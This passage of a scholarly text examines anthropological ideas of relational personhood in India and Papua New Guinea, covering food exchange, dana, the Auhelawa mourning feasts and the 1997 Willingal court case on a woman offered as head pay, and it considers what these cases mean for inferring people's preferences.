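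The 1968 scores cannot distinguish the maximal strategy from the minimal one, because someone who exchanges food with everybody and someone who exchanges it with nobody both score zero. In Kishan Garhi, the Jat cultivators, who had once been the local gentry, had the same food score as the merchants. Marriott therefore needed evidence about more than food to tell a ruler from a merchant, and he drew on other people's ethnographies. Coverage is also a question, since Parkin (1997) points out in *Caste, Kinship, and Identity in India* that the varna scheme leaves out the Untouchables, the castes at the very bottom, and that south India has a wide gap between Brahmans and Shudras.

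"Pessimal" describes the servant's rank, and he may be doing better in other ways. Marriott had noted in 1968 that a servant who accepted kacca bread could, in an emergency, address the master who fed him as "mother-and-father" and legitimately beg for help. Loudly acknowledging his dependence would generally get him some extra pay or a loan. A household that needs food and insurance more than standing might reasonably choose to receive.

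### Soil, houses and sin

Valentine Daniel extended the idea of shared substance beyond food. His *Fluid Signs* (1984) describes a Tamil village in south India where people thought that the soil's qualities entered them through the crops they ate and the water they drank. Before settling somewhere, a family wanted to know whether the soil suited people of its caste. Villagers also spoke of a house as conceived and born, cast its horoscope, and expected its character and the family's to affect each other. Someone who believes this has a reason not to move that a list of the house's features would leave out, because moving would change the person.

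In *The Gift, the Indian Gift and the 'Indian Gift'*, Parry (1986) describes *dana*, a religious gift that carries the giver's sins to the recipient. The Brahman priests of Benares, who receive such gifts from pilgrims and mourners, compared themselves to a sewer through which their patrons' moral filth passed. In theory, a priest could "digest" the sin by performing certain rites and giving away more than he had received. The priests could not afford to give away that much, and they sadly admitted that they did not know the correct rites. They expected leprosy, an early and terrible death, and then hell. The giver also shares in the sin if the priest puts the gift to bad use. He should therefore choose a worthy recipient, but a man who is willing to accept is almost by definition unworthy.

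The recipient of dana must never give anything back. Return gifts keep moka going, but they would spoil dana. The same rule applies to a bride, whom her parents give as the supreme gift. Parry and Parkin both report that her family should afterwards accept nothing from her husband's side, not even a glass of water. This is a problem for Mauss, who argued in his essay on the gift that people must make a return because a gift contains something of the giver. In Parry's material, the gift must not return to the giver because it contains something of them.

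Other specialists on India told Parry that these ideas were peculiar to Benares and similar centres of learning. He replied with reports from Travancore, Tamil Nadu and Gujarat, and with Gloria Raheja's study of a north Indian village. To send misfortune away, people there gave dana almost daily to Brahmans, Barbers, Sweepers and the families their daughters had married into. But Raheja also found a second kind of gift, which people expected to be mutual, and Parry sees little sign that these gifts contained the giver. So the belief is probably widespread, but it doesn't apply to every gift.

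The rite serves the pilgrim's welfare, but the priests say it harms them because they take on sin with the pilgrim's money. A bystander who saw the gift would naturally assume that it left the priest better off. An economist can accommodate the priest's view by treating the gift as a bundle of cash and sin, much like a wage for dangerous work, but only if he knows about the sin, which a record of payments would not show.

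### Permeable and partible persons

By the 1990s, anthropologists were using "dividual" for the people of both Kishan Garhi and Mount Hagen. In 1997 Cecilia Busby argued that the word covered two different ideas. She had done fieldwork in a fishing village in Kerala, in south-west India, and compared her findings with what Strathern and others had written about Melanesia.

Busby describes the Indian person as whole but permeable, because blood, semen, milk and food flow between bodies. A man is male all the way through because of his body, and he remains so whoever he is dealing with. The partible Melanesian person can detach parts of himself, as the Hagen husband does with his pig, and whether he appears wholly male depends on whom he is dealing with. A substance that flows out of an Indian person carries something of that person into someone else, whereas a Melanesian gift makes the relation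 between the two parties visible.

If Busby is right, the preferences of the two kinds of person would be hard to learn for different reasons. A permeable person could have one ranking at any time, which changes gradually as food, company and place change the person. Recent choices would then be better evidence than old ones. A partible person could have several rankings at the same time, like the imaginary Hagen husband with his pig. More recent data about him would help only if the observer also knew who else was present. These are inferences from Busby's contrast, which concerns bodies and gender. Ideas about blood and milk are not evidence of how consistently a Keralan fisherman chooses.

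The villagers Busby studied were Catholics, and some of the Bengalis Inden and Nicholas studied were Muslims. Ideas about flowing substance evidently do not depend on Hindu doctrine, so "the Hindu person" is too narrow a name for the people who hold them.

### Whose categories?

Critics have charged that Marriott based a theory of all South Asians on Hindu texts and upper-caste ideas. The charge fits the 1976 theory better than the food tables, which came from a village. However, the talk about purity that Marriott first heard there came largely from high-caste people.

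Even the texts give Marriott uneven support. Scholars held a series of meetings between 1976 and 1982 to test his theory against Indian ideas of karma, the doctrine that a person's deeds determine later rebirths. Wendy O'Flaherty, who edited the first volume of papers, thought the theory did well, but a reviewer, Richard Salomon, thought other papers in the volume contradicted her. Levitt sides with Marriott about stories, such as one in which the status of polluted Brahmans is contagious and follows them from one life to the next. But he reports that much of the early Buddhist canon treats a person's deeds as their own, like a treasure nobody else can share, while other passages let people transfer merit. Parkin likewise says that karma is generally a matter for the individual and not for the caste. If one being carries its own moral account through many lives, that account is at least as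 bounded as anything in Western law.

According to Parkin, upper castes attribute the low castes' position to polluting work and to habits such as eating meat and drinking alcohol. A caste can give up these habits fairly easily, but it often struggles to convince others that it has. Upper castes say in effect "Once a Chamar always a Chamar" (Chamars are traditionally leatherworkers). Lower castes more often trace their position to an ancestor who ate beef by mistake, or whom a wicked Brahman tricked into eating it. On their account the fault was an accident that ritual could put right. They might well agree that food can change a person's standing and still deny that their own bodies contain an inferior code.

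Marriott's defence was that he was building an alternative social science. In *Interpreting Indian Society* (1976), he contrasted it with the work of Louis Dumont, who explained caste by an opposition between purity and impurity. He later set his approach against those of Marx, Durkheim and Lévi-Strauss as well. He thought that Western sociology had taken its basic terms, including the bounded individual, from Western common sense, and that a sociology of India should start from Indian terms, such as mixing and heating. Swarajya's obituary, *McKim Marriott 1924-2024*, attributes to Marriott and Inden a passage suggesting that scholars might do well to become somewhat like the South Asians they study. The obituary also accepts an objection by Prem Saran, an Indian civil servant turned anthropologist, that both Dumont and Marriott make the Hindu person sound deficient.

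The defence has some force, because if sociologists may build theories from European notions of the person, they can hardly object in principle to one that starts from Indian notions. But it makes the complaint about upper-caste sources more serious. Marriott preferred his categories because they were Indian, so it matters which Indians hold them. He cannot easily call them a deliberate fiction, as Strathern could with her contrast between Melanesia and the West.

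In the 1980s, Mattison Mines collected life histories in Tamil Nadu. The people he interviewed described private goals, quarrels with their families over those goals, and decisions they took responsibility for. Many had acted on their goals only later in life, when they had become senior in their households and had fewer elders to obey. A fieldworker who had met one of them at twenty-five, working in the trade his father had picked, might have concluded that he had no wishes of his own about his work.

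Mines's life-story interviews invite a speaker to present himself as the hero, and a man of fifty may credit his younger self with plans he formed much later. Still, they provide a kind of evidence that Marriott's theory needed and largely lacked. Suppose a son has wanted to leave the family shop since he was twenty and leaves only after his father dies, thirty years later. Marriott could say that new work and new company had changed him. The son would say that he had wanted to leave all along, but his father had made the decision for him until then.

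## Mourning feasts among Christians in Papua New Guinea

When someone dies in Auhelawa, a society on Normanby Island off the south-eastern tip of Papua New Guinea, the relatives have to settle whether the food at the mourning feast is a gift from one lineage to another or a meal that everyone shares. They can disagree about this even while they are cooking. Schram did fieldwork in Auhelawa in 2004 and 2006. It has about thirty matrilineages (groups that trace descent through women) spread along the island's south coast. Methodists founded a mission there in 1902, Catholics followed in the 1950s, and everyone now claims to be a Christian.

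### A gift the giver may not eat

People in Auhelawa belong to their mother's lineage, not their father's. They call their father's lineage their "father's grave" and treat it with respect all their lives, keeping out of its cemeteries and avoiding its members' names. When their father or anyone else in his lineage dies, they bring the bereaved lineage a gift of food. The recipients owe a return gift when somebody in the giver's lineage dies. This return should match the first gift exactly, in amount and in kind, whereas in moka it should be larger.

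The gift is called *bwabwale*, and so is the rule that the giver may not eat any of it. At one feast, Schram's adoptive mother helped cook some of the food she had brought, but only in the hosts' saucepans. The hosts borrowed hers to cook a meal for her family. If she had cooked the gift in her own pans, they would have become forbidden to her as well. The rule divides everyone present into two sides, each of which needs the other in order to mourn properly. If a man crossed over and worked beside his father's kin in their cemetery, people would ask why he was on that side instead of this one.

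The alternative is *masele*, which means "light" and recalls the conversion to Christianity. Visitors bring no gifts and observe no taboos, and they eat with their fathers' lineage. Ideally, nobody even wails. Some people value masele because it is Christian, but most like it because it avoids taboos that interfere with normal life.

Schram describes the mourners in bwabwale as persons who can act because of their ties to others, and the mourners in masele as autonomous individuals who make relationships by sharing. But a congregation in Auhelawa is supposed to have "one mind". Worshippers silently support the prayer leader in their own thoughts, and preachers talk about what "you and I" believe, never about what "I" believe. Masele therefore treats mourners as separate but alike, whereas an economist would expect separate individuals to have different tastes. Someone who would have preferred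 to exchange gifts would presumably find it hard to say so at a masele meal.

### The pig on Monday

A Catholic woman died on a Friday in August 2004. Her children, led by her eldest son, met to plan the mourning. He managed a large trade store, was active in the parish and usually spoke of bwabwale as a relic. He announced worship, a burial and a common meal for that day, and another small meal on Monday. He also wanted Saturday's sports and the market to go ahead, although people would normally have cancelled them out of respect. Everyone understood that the family did not want bwabwale.

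Even on the Friday, the people explaining events to Schram pointed out signs of it. The gravediggers had touched the corpse, so they were forbidden to everyone else and ate apart. Before the meal, a host went along a row of guests and dabbed water on their hands. This released them from a traditional ban on washing, which they had been under for less than a day.

On Monday people were cooking the shared food when someone down the road blew a conch. A large group of men from another lineage marched in with a pig, baskets of yams and a long tree trunk with ceremonial yams tied to it. They planted the trunk in the middle of the village. Schram asked the son what was happening. "I don't know," he said, half joking. "I'm a bit scared!" The visitors' arrival meant that the party was no longer masele. One of them later said that "everything changed" when they appeared, and explained that his uncle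 had told him to bring the pig.

The family had not preferred a traditional feast, though someone who heard only that they had received a pig and yams might conclude that they had. The visitor's preference is unclear, since he was acting on his uncle's instructions. Schram doubts that one side can turn a feast into bwabwale merely by presenting a gift, because others have to treat it as one. But the hosts evidently could not rule out bwabwale just by deciding against it.

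He attributes this to how clearly people understand the two kinds of feast. They can state the rules of bwabwale in full, but mostly define masele by what it leaves out. He compares masele to a comedy sketch by Mike Nichols and Elaine May about a $65 funeral, where the coffin and hearse cost extra. Guests who see no gifts may conclude that nobody is mourning. The reason may also be simpler, since one determined lineage can start an exchange, but a feast without gifts requires every guest to hold back.

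### A dead man's wishes

In Schram's second case, in January 2006, his adoptive father's lineage was putting cement headstones on the graves of several members who had died over the years, rather than holding a funeral. When Schram asked what gifts people would bring, one host scoffed that the food was only *teibolo* (from "table"), free to everyone like a meal from a missionary's table. Another admitted privately that they might accept some gifts after all, and that people disagreed about it.

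The men working in the cemetery had carefully measured a timber frame for the cement, but it was too long for the grave. While they worked, hosts and visitors had been arguing about gifts. Everyone agreed that one of the dead, a pastor, had taken offence and interfered with the frame. Before he died, he had told his children to remember him with masele only. The next morning hosts and visitors went together into the cemetery, where visitors do not normally go. They prayed to the dead man for forgiveness and asked him to ask God to forgive them too. Then the men finished the work, and everybody ate together.

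In Schram's interpretation, the mourners needed the logic of bwabwale to achieve masele. In a traditional feast, the dead person's spirit watches to see that people show respect, and each mourner has a particular kinship tie to the dead. The pastor could settle the argument because both hosts and visitors accepted that they were bound to him in this way.

It was also the only one of the two feasts at which one person's stated preference prevailed, and the preference was the dead man's. People in Auhelawa hold that children should always honour a father's dying wish, and they often cite such wishes to justify masele. This is convenient for anyone who doesn't want to take on a debt in pigs. A sceptic about spirits would say that the living made the decision and attributed it to him. But anyone who had asked the living the day before would have found them arguing, with no decision made.

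### What sort of claim is "dividual"?

Schram concludes from these cases that "individual" and "dividual" are frames, assumptions that people make about themselves and others to interpret an act, and not types of human being or culture. He draws on the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who held that people act in ways that let others see what they are doing, and that their shared accounts of an act help to determine its effects. The visitors with the conch left very little doubt about what they were doing. At an ordinary feast, the same woman may wail for her father as a child of his lineage's men, bow her head as one of the congregation when a prayer leader appears, then return to wailing.

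In *Afterword*, Lambek similarly suggests that the two may be incommensurable forms of perception and not distinct social types. "Incommensurable" seems too strong for Auhelawa, where people comfortably say that a feast is a mix of bwabwale and masele.

Schram's view of frames fits his reading of the dividual as a thought experiment. That reading suits Strathern, although Schram concedes in a footnote that she also describes her idea of agency as "Melanesian". It suits Marriott less well. He wrote that a complete model of a society must rest on its "pervasive indigenous assumptions", so he almost certainly believed that such assumptions existed and were widespread.

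The readers who take the dividual as an empirical claim also have a point. If nobody in Melanesia ever acted as though relations made the person, we would learn little about Melanesia from the thought experiment. Schram makes an empirical claim too, that people in Auhelawa have two ways of accounting for a feast and use both. He rejects the further inference that because people there use a frame, they are the kind of being it describes, and his two feasts give him good grounds for that.

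Sahlins blamed the spread of the word "dividual" on "some confusion between personhood and kinship relations". The two are easy to confuse in Auhelawa. A woman's duty to bring yams to her father's lineage is part of kinship, but it does not imply that she is partly composed of that lineage when she sells fish at the market.

In *The Judgment of God and the Non-elephantine Zoo*, Bialecki warns against treating all dividuals as one kind. The title comes from a remark attributed to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, that talking about non-linear equations is like talking about the zoology of non-elephants. Similarly, people who are not modern Western individuals may have little in common, as Busby's comparison of Kerala with Melanesia showed.

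### Saved one at a time

If Christianity gradually turns relational people into individuals, the mixed feasts in Auhelawa may be only a stage in that change. Joel Robbins has made the best-known argument that such a change happens, based on fieldwork among the Urapmin, a small group in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. The Urapmin took up charismatic Christianity in the late 1970s and gave up their old religion, although no Western missionaries had worked among them directly.

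Robbins's *Becoming Sinners* (2004), as Bialecki and Daswani summarise it, describes how Urapmin converts learned that God saves people one at a time. Robbins titled an earlier article on the subject "My wife can't break off part of her belief and give it to me". The title suggests that an Urapmin wife cannot share her faith in the way a Hagen husband can detach a pig from himself and give it to someone else.

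The Urapmin still garden on land that kin groups own, and they depend on one another for food and support. Their obligations keep drawing them back into a life that, as converts to Christianity, they are supposed to rise above, and they feel this as a moral failure. Bialecki and Daswani describe their trouble as being "not individual enough". Individualism here is a value that people strive for, and it may be a poor description of how they actually live. Robbins later argued in *Dumont's hierarchical dynamism* that one can recognise the importance of relationships in some Christian traditions without playing down their individualism. A record of an Urapmin convert's week might show a great deal of sharing but not the standard by which he judged the week a failure.

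In *Partible penitents* (2010), Mosko denied that converts had become individualists. He reinterpreted other people's ethnographies of four Melanesian peoples, including the Urapmin, and added his own material on the North Mekeo. He argued that converts give parts of their persons to God and receive detached parts of God, Jesus, the Holy Spirit or the Devil. On this view, Melanesians converted quickly because Christianity worked much as their own exchanges did. He suggested that Western Christians are partible too. In *Unbecoming individuals*, he extended the argument to the early church and the Protestant Reformation. Believers may look like individuals, and may even think they are, but he considers this an effect of the underlying exchanges.

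The Journal of the Royal Anthropological Institute published Mosko's article in 2010 with comments from the ethnographers whose work he had reinterpreted. Robbins replied that converts regard Christianity as new, and that anthropologists should take them seriously. He used the term "continuity thinking" for treating a new religion as the old one in a different form. He also objected that if Christians everywhere are dividual, the concept no longer describes anything specific to Melanesia. Frederick Errington and Deborah Gewertz added that Mosko treated every exchange as dividual. Mosko had also used John Barker's work on the Maisin, and in 2019 Barker published a further critique, *Converts, Christians and anthropologists*.

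Robbins's appeal to what converts say is weaker than it first appears, because a religion that preaches rebirth gives them a reason to say that everything has changed. But the worse problem is with Mosko's position, which is as hard to test as Marriott's theory of shared substance because it counts even a believer who insists that he is an individual as a dividual.

Bialecki reports that Mosko, in his reply to the comments, conceded that outside ritual the people he calls dividual "interact in ways compatible with the tenets of possessive individualism". (Possessive individualism is the idea that people own themselves and their capacities and owe nothing to society for them.) So a man might be partible while he prays and a bounded individual when he buys rice an hour later. Bialecki thinks Robbins came closer to the truth, because Robbins described a process of becoming individual that was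 always incomplete, whereas Mosko described believers as thoroughly dividual from the start.

### Both, but when?

A compromise existed before the dispute began. In 1998 Edward LiPuma argued that persons everywhere have both individual and dividual aspects, in proportions that vary with history. Two years later, other anthropologists described the view that everyone is both as the current wisdom in their discipline.

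There is good evidence from outside Melanesia that Christians can hold more than one idea of the person. Coleman finds several competing ideas among Christians in Sweden who preach health and wealth. Bialecki spent years with the Vineyard, a movement of charismatic churches that began in Southern California. Its middle-class members admire plain, sincere speech and distrust the theatrical preaching of older Pentecostals. Yet when a thought seems unlike their own, they may take it to be God's and pass it on to the person it seems to concern, unless they think that would be awkward. They also pray to drive out demons, a rite in which a person has to act like someone spirits can enter, though its purpose is to leave that person more self-possessed.

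LiPuma's thesis that people are part individual and part dividual is probably true, but it explains little about any particular act. Bialecki compares three studies that all find both aspects. Richard Werbner's street prophets in Botswana take a patient's sickness into their own bodies and soon afterwards pursue pay and fame for themselves. Girish Daswani's Ghanaian women, facing a health crisis, have to decide whether to reconcile their church with their ancestral spirits or have the spirits cast out. Aparecida Vilaça's Wari', in the Brazilian Amazon, expect to become complete individuals only in heaven, where they will live in separate houses and never see one another. The shifts take moments in Botswana and perhaps weeks in Ghana, while the Wari' expect theirs only after death, and LiPuma's thesis doesn't account for these differences.

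Bialecki and Daswani call that sort of answer "milk-and-water" and try to restate the question. They treat individuals and dividuals as different solutions to a problem people face everywhere. How open should one be to others, which parts of oneself can one give away, and how vulnerable is one to spirits? The answers can vary independently, so there is no reason to expect them to fall into two sets.

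They illustrate this with an event at the parliament building in Port Moresby in December 2013. The Speaker, Theo Zurenuoc, ordered carved masks and poles to be cut down with a chainsaw because he believed that they exerted an evil spiritual influence. Andrew Moutu, the director of the national museum and a former doctoral student of Strathern's, protested that Zurenuoc was blaming Satan and his spirits for the country's economic and social troubles. Zurenuoc, an evangelical Christian, thus spoke as though carvings could get inside people, while Moutu defended Melanesian tradition but spoke as though people were responsible for themselves. Other Christian bodies, including the Catholic bishops, sided with Moutu on the carvings.

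Breaking one scale into several questions is an improvement. But Bialecki and Daswani don't explain how to measure openness or vulnerability, or what makes a person move from one answer to another. Their account can describe almost anybody after the event, but as it stands it predicts very little.

Suppose a woman from Auhelawa brings yams to ten mourning feasts. At six of them she treats the yams as bwabwale and eats none, and at the other four she treats the meal as masele and eats with everyone else. A model given only her country or culture would do best by always predicting that she won't eat, and would be wrong at four of the ten feasts. More data from her neighbours would not help much, because they also switch between the two frames. A model that was also given the frame she used at each feast would be right every time.

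In bwabwale, lineages give to and owe one another, so the woman's refusal to eat is not evidence that she dislikes yams. In masele, she is one mourner among equals, and what she puts on her plate may well reflect her taste. An average score for how "relational" Papua New Guineans are would not distinguish the two cases.

Knowing her culture is still useful, because an observer can then recognize bwabwale as a possibility, which it would not be for a member of the Vineyard in California. But the observer cannot infer from her culture which frame applies today, and the people present may not agree on that either. On the Monday in August 2004, the visitors were sure that the feast had become bwabwale, but the son running it said he did not know.

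## A young woman offered as compensation: the Willingal case of 1997

In April 1996, two tribes near Minj, in the same province as Mount Hagen, were settling a debt over a man's death. One tribe offered pigs and the dead man's eldest daughter, Miriam Willingal, an eighteen-year-old student. On 3 May the *Post-Courier* reported the arrangement under the headline "Girl Sold in Death Compensation", and a rights group took the matter to the National Court. The judge's decision, *In re Miriam Willingal* (Injia 1997), quotes the witnesses' sworn statements at length, so readers can compare what Miriam said with what her relatives said about her.

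### A skull in a netbag

Miriam's father, Koidam Willingal, was a leader of the Kumu Kanem, a clan of the Tangilka tribe. His mother came from the Tau Kanem, a clan of the Konumbuka tribe. In about 1979 the Tangilka went to war with a third tribe, and he left his wives and children with his mother's relatives on Konumbuka land while he stayed on his own land. The war lasted fifteen years. Miriam grew up partly with Toni Boma, her father's cousin on the Konumbuka side, and partly with Sam Imene, a lecturer at an agricultural college who had married her father's sister.

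On 12 April 1996, according to the witnesses (the judge gives the 26th), police came into the mountains to look for another Tangilka man, Robert Mond. They shot Mond, then shot Koidam Willingal at his own house some distance away. The Konumbuka reasoned that the police would never have come so far inland if the Tangilka had not drawn them there, so Willingal's own tribe had indirectly caused his death. Andrew Strathern and Stewart point out that compensation for a killing requires someone to hold responsible. The Konumbuka chose the Tangilka partly for a practical reason, which Boma said was that they could not ask the police for payment.

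They asked for 20,000 kina (the national currency), twenty-five pigs and two women. People in Minj call this kind of payment, from a dead man's tribe to his mother's, "head pay". Boma explained that a man's maternal relatives are the keepers of his health and that their goodwill determines how long he lives. The Konumbuka believed that their goodwill had protected Koidam through the whole war. John Muke, a university lecturer from Koidam's own clan, said that the Tau Kanem saw themselves as Koidam's "root people" and him as their transplant.

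Muke also explained why the demand included women. When a man dies, his mother's brothers may ask for one of their sister's granddaughters to return to them as a wife. People call this returning a skull in a netbag, the looped string bag in which women carry crops and babies. Stewart and Strathern (1997) report in *Netbags Revisited* that in the Wahgi area, which includes Minj, "netbag" can also mean a bride or a womb, and that people use the skull phrase when brothers offer a girl in marriage to their mother's clan. The clan that once gave away a woman thus receives another who will bear its children.

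In Marilyn Strathern's terms, Koidam was a person composed partly of his mother's clan, and the clan wanted that part returned. A woman descended from him could return it in a way that cash could not.

The Kumu Kanem also owed the Tau Kanem other large debts. According to Muke, five Tau Kanem women had married into the clan through Koidam's connections and borne ten sons, while the Kumu Kanem women who married into the Tau Kanem had not yet had enough children to match this. Kumu Kanem refugees had also lived on Konumbuka land since 1979 without paying rent. So the Kumu Kanem handed over twenty-four pigs and agreed in principle that one of their daughters would marry a Tau Kanem man. They thought Miriam was an ideal choice.

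### Could she refuse?

The four main witnesses disagreed about how much choice a woman has once her tribe has made such a promise.

| Witness | Connection to the case | Could a woman refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| John Muke | Member of the clan that offered Miriam | Yes. Girls choose their own husbands, and the debt stays open until one of them marries in |
| Toni Boma | Member of the tribe that made the demand; helped to raise Miriam | Yes. He could wait years, and another woman would do |
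| Sam Imene | Miriam's guardian; member of neither tribe | No. Once the tribe decides to send a woman, she has no choice |
| Miriam Willingal | The woman concerned | She feared that if she did, the Konumbuka would harm other women |

Muke impressed Injia most, and his account of the custom is much the fullest. But he belonged to the clan that stood to clear its debt, and he was staying with his wife's Tau Kanem relatives when the shooting happened. He said that if Miriam refused, the Tau Kanem would ask for proper compensation for the years her family had used their land, and the two groups' good relations would suffer. Even on his account, the Kumu Kanem had given up something of hers, since he thought it reasonable for her to lose her birthright in her father's tribe. If she wanted to marry a man of her own choice, he said, she would have to consult her father's maternal uncles instead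 of her own clan.

Imene's version was harsher. He said the dead man's immediate family had decided to ask Miriam to marry into the Konumbuka so that the Konumbuka would not chase the refugees off their land. Her father's two wives and their children lived there and risked harm and eviction. Others had contributed to the twenty-four pigs and would want repayment with interest from Miriam's immediate family. If she married a Konumbuka man, the compensation still due would fall substantially and she would escape the extra burden. Imene had reasons to dislike the arrangement, because as her guardian he had paid for her education and hoped she would become financially independent. Still, he had less to gain from it than Muke or Boma.

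### What Miriam said

On 9 May the *Post-Courier* quoted Miriam as saying, "I am not prepared to marry". She wanted to finish her courses and get a job. Her affidavit, sworn on 28 May, is longer and more complicated.

She said the Konumbuka had pressed their demand strongly and continuously throughout the funeral, without naming any particular woman. The men of her own kin group were afraid because they were living on Konumbuka land. They asked her to go, telling her there were no other eligible girls in the clan. She answered that she would go as her father's head pay, provided she could finish her education first.

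She was unhappy about this answer. She felt depressed, unable to think clearly, and "ashamed at being used as a form of payment". Nobody had told her whom she was to marry. She wanted technical training, which would take several years, and then a job, because she did not want to live by subsistence farming. She was not afraid of Boma, who was like a father to her, but she did not trust the younger Konumbuka men to be as patient. She said she had gone to the press hoping that somebody might help her.

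A single consistent ranking could fit all of this. She would most prefer to finish her studies and choose her own husband, with her family safe. Below that would be finishing her studies and then marrying a Konumbuka man, and below that, refusing him and seeing the women of her tribe come to harm. An economist would accept this ranking, but it would fit equally well whether she was acting from fear or from duty. A man who hands his wallet to a robber also has a consistent preference for losing his money over losing his life.

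To tell whether Miriam agreed out of duty or fear, one would have to know what she would have said if her family had been safe whatever she answered, and nobody asked her that. If she would still have gone, she probably felt that she owed it to her father or to his mother's people. Her offer to go as *his* head pay and her trust in Boma are some sign of this. But she never said that she owed anyone a marriage, and when Imene spoke of what she would owe, he meant pigs. The reason she gave for agreeing was fear for the other girls and women.

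Her statements are therefore best read as a preference against the marriage and a conditional promise she made mostly under threat, perhaps also from some sense of obligation. Calling them two conflicting preferences would be misleading because it would place the conflict inside Miriam, when by her own account it was between her and the men who had come to ask her.

Her condition that she finish her studies before going was also compatible with Boma's position, since he said he was willing to wait several years. The court could have reconciled the two affidavits by recording a postponed marriage, but that would have ignored nearly everything she said apart from the promise itself.

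### The ruling

The Individual and Community Rights Advocacy Forum (ICRAF), a group that promotes constitutional rights in Papua New Guinea, brought the case after seeing the headline. The constitution lets a group with an interest in the rule of law apply on someone else's behalf. Miriam told the judge that she had received threats to her life and safety, but would not give details or name anyone. With her consent, he placed her in the care of a priest and nuns at a nearby Catholic church until the case was over.

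Courts in Papua New Guinea treat custom as law unless it conflicts with the constitution or a statute, or is "repugnant to the general principles of humanity", so Injia first had to establish what the custom was. He found no clear evidence of a custom of handing over women by force. The mother's tribe asks for a young woman, and the dead man's tribe accepts on behalf of all its members. Later, perhaps after generations, a woman courts a man from the other tribe and marries him for bride price in the usual way. Her decision appears voluntary, but men make the commitment, since women have no right to make one for the tribe. Injia found that the pressure on a girl grows the more closely she is related to the dead man and the nearer she is to marrying age, and that nothing protects her if some of the men use threats.

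Injia then found that Miriam had not consented. She had said yes, on a condition, and he did not explain why her answer did not count. Presumably he thought that a yes given in fear is not consent, which would be a good reason. But consent under kin obligation is hard to judge, because obligations normally make refusal uncomfortable. If any pressure from relatives cancelled a yes, a daughter who takes in her mother after a fall because her brother expects it would not have consented either. But even a yes obtained by threats would count as consent if no amount of pressure could cancel it.

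The country's Marriage Act protects a woman who objects to a customary marriage from "excessive pressure" or hardship, but it does not define "excessive". One reasonable test is whether the woman fears her relatives' disappointment or something they would do to make her agree. By that test, threats to beat other women are plainly excessive. Eviction is a harder case, because the Konumbuka had lent the land out of kinship and could say they were only ending a favour. But they would have been ending it because of Miriam's answer about marriage, and her mother would have been among those who lost their homes.

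ICRAF had claimed violations of six constitutional rights, and Injia decided the case on two. Under Section 32, nobody is obliged to do anything the law does not require. Injia held that even a general request for women as head pay obliges every young woman of the tribe to look first for a husband in the other tribe. Section 55 gives all citizens equal rights regardless of sex, and he saw no evidence that the custom put eligible Konumbuka men under similar pressure.

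The argument from equality seems stronger to me because it does not depend on whether a particular woman felt forced. The Tau Kanem needed a bridegroom as well as a bride, but any man would do, and nobody told a young man at a funeral that his people's homes depended on him.

In February 1997 Injia declared the custom of requesting women as head pay unlawful and ordered the two tribes to abandon it. He permanently barred them from enforcing it on Miriam "by request, threat, force or otherwise". Because the order covered requests, Boma would arguably have breached it even by politely asking Miriam to consider a Konumbuka husband for her father's sake. Section 32 also states that it is not meant to deny the existence of social and family obligations. Injia quoted that clause but did not discuss it.

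Still, there is a good practical reason to bar requests. Miriam would not name the people who had threatened her, even to a judge who offered her protection. If the law forbade only threats, a woman in her position would have to accuse her own relatives in public before it could help her. Barring requests spares her that, but it also bars requests that she could have refused without fear.

### Persons and payments

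Injia's broadest reason was that "living men or women" should never form part of a compensation payment. He did not object to bride price, or to head pay in pigs and money. His ruling therefore depended on a firm distinction between persons and things, under which only things could be used to settle a debt.

Pottage (2004), in *The fabrication of persons and things*, argues that courts make this distinction rather than find it in nature, and that a legal person need not match any human being's psychology or biology. Injia, who later became chief justice, might not have been surprised by this idea. Demian, in *The magic of the court*, quotes him telling an audience in Canberra in 2015 that law "defines everything we see and hear going on around us".

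Marilyn Strathern observes that the appeal to human rights helped to make Miriam a person in the eyes of the court, with an implied contrast to a thing. In her view, people in the Papua New Guinea Highlands also make a distinction of sorts between persons and things, but they make it through politics and ritual, and not where Europeans would expect. Her account of moka suggests why. If a pig can be a detachable part of the man who gives it, then a woman who goes to another clan alongside pigs may be the part of Koidam that his mother's people have come to fetch, and not necessarily an object like a sack of rice.

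The *Post-Courier*'s headline, "Girl Sold", describes the case as a sale. It leaves out that Koidam's grieving maternal kin had sheltered his family for seventeen years, and that a Konumbuka bridegroom would still have had to pay bride price for Miriam. *The compensation page* (Schram 2020) finds that newspapers in Papua New Guinea regularly use such stories to show a liberal order meeting a relational one. Some versions stress mutual debt and others present the gift as a symbol of commitment to civil order, but the *Post-Courier*'s headline does neither.

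But the people involved spoke of payment themselves, so the court and the press did not impose that language on them. Boma listed women with pigs and money as the forms that head pay takes, and spoke of "collecting the payment". Miriam said that she felt ashamed of being a payment. ICRAF collected these affidavits, and its lawyers may have supplied some of the wording, but it is hard to believe that they invented her shame. She had grown up within the relations that Muke described, and she still felt humiliated.

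If everything Muke and Boma said about Koidam is true, the Konumbuka had lost a man who was partly theirs, and we can understand why they wanted a woman of his blood. But it does not follow that Miriam had to make up for the loss. Imene said that no woman need go if the pigs and money were enough, and Boma would have accepted another Tangilka woman years later. Miriam was also as relational a person as her father. Imene and his wife had raised her and paid for her schooling, so by the same reasoning they had a claim to see her qualify. An account of persons as made of relations implies that many people had claims on Miriam, but it cannot settle whose claim should win, or whether any of them extended to her marriage.

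### Who was asked, who decided, and who was left out

Before anyone asked Miriam, men of the two tribes had decided that a woman would go as compensation. When her clansmen did ask, they wanted her to agree to something they had already promised. Injia asked her directly, had her live somewhere safer while the case went on, and then made the decision himself. He also ordered ICRAF to interview her separately from the other witnesses, but according to the dates in the judgment, he gave that order on 21 June, more than three weeks after she had sworn her affidavit.

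Her kin did consider her welfare. Muke argued that with her father dead and his clan scattered, she would be better off in the care of her great-uncles, on whose land her father had owned large blocks of coffee. Miriam also wanted security, but she thought it would come from a qualification and a wage, and Muke did not defer to her view of her own welfare.

Injia accepted what she said and extended the protection to every woman in Minj. He did so uneasily, warning that outsiders and educated Papua New Guineans should be slow to judge customs whose purposes they only partly understand. He also admitted the irony of striking down a custom under a constitution that promises respect for traditional ways of life. But he concluded that bad customs must give way, "no matter how painful" this might be for the people concerned.

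Miriam's own family could have suffered some of the pain. Her mother and her younger brothers and sisters were still on Konumbuka land, and Injia made no order about their right to stay there. The Tau Kanem would presumably have broken his second order by evicting them to force Miriam into a marriage, but not by simply asking for seventeen years' rent, which Muke had predicted they would do. Injia also did not cancel the debt for the twenty-four pigs, and according to Imene, Miriam would have a major part in repaying it whomever she married.

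## Experiments on choosing for oneself and for relatives

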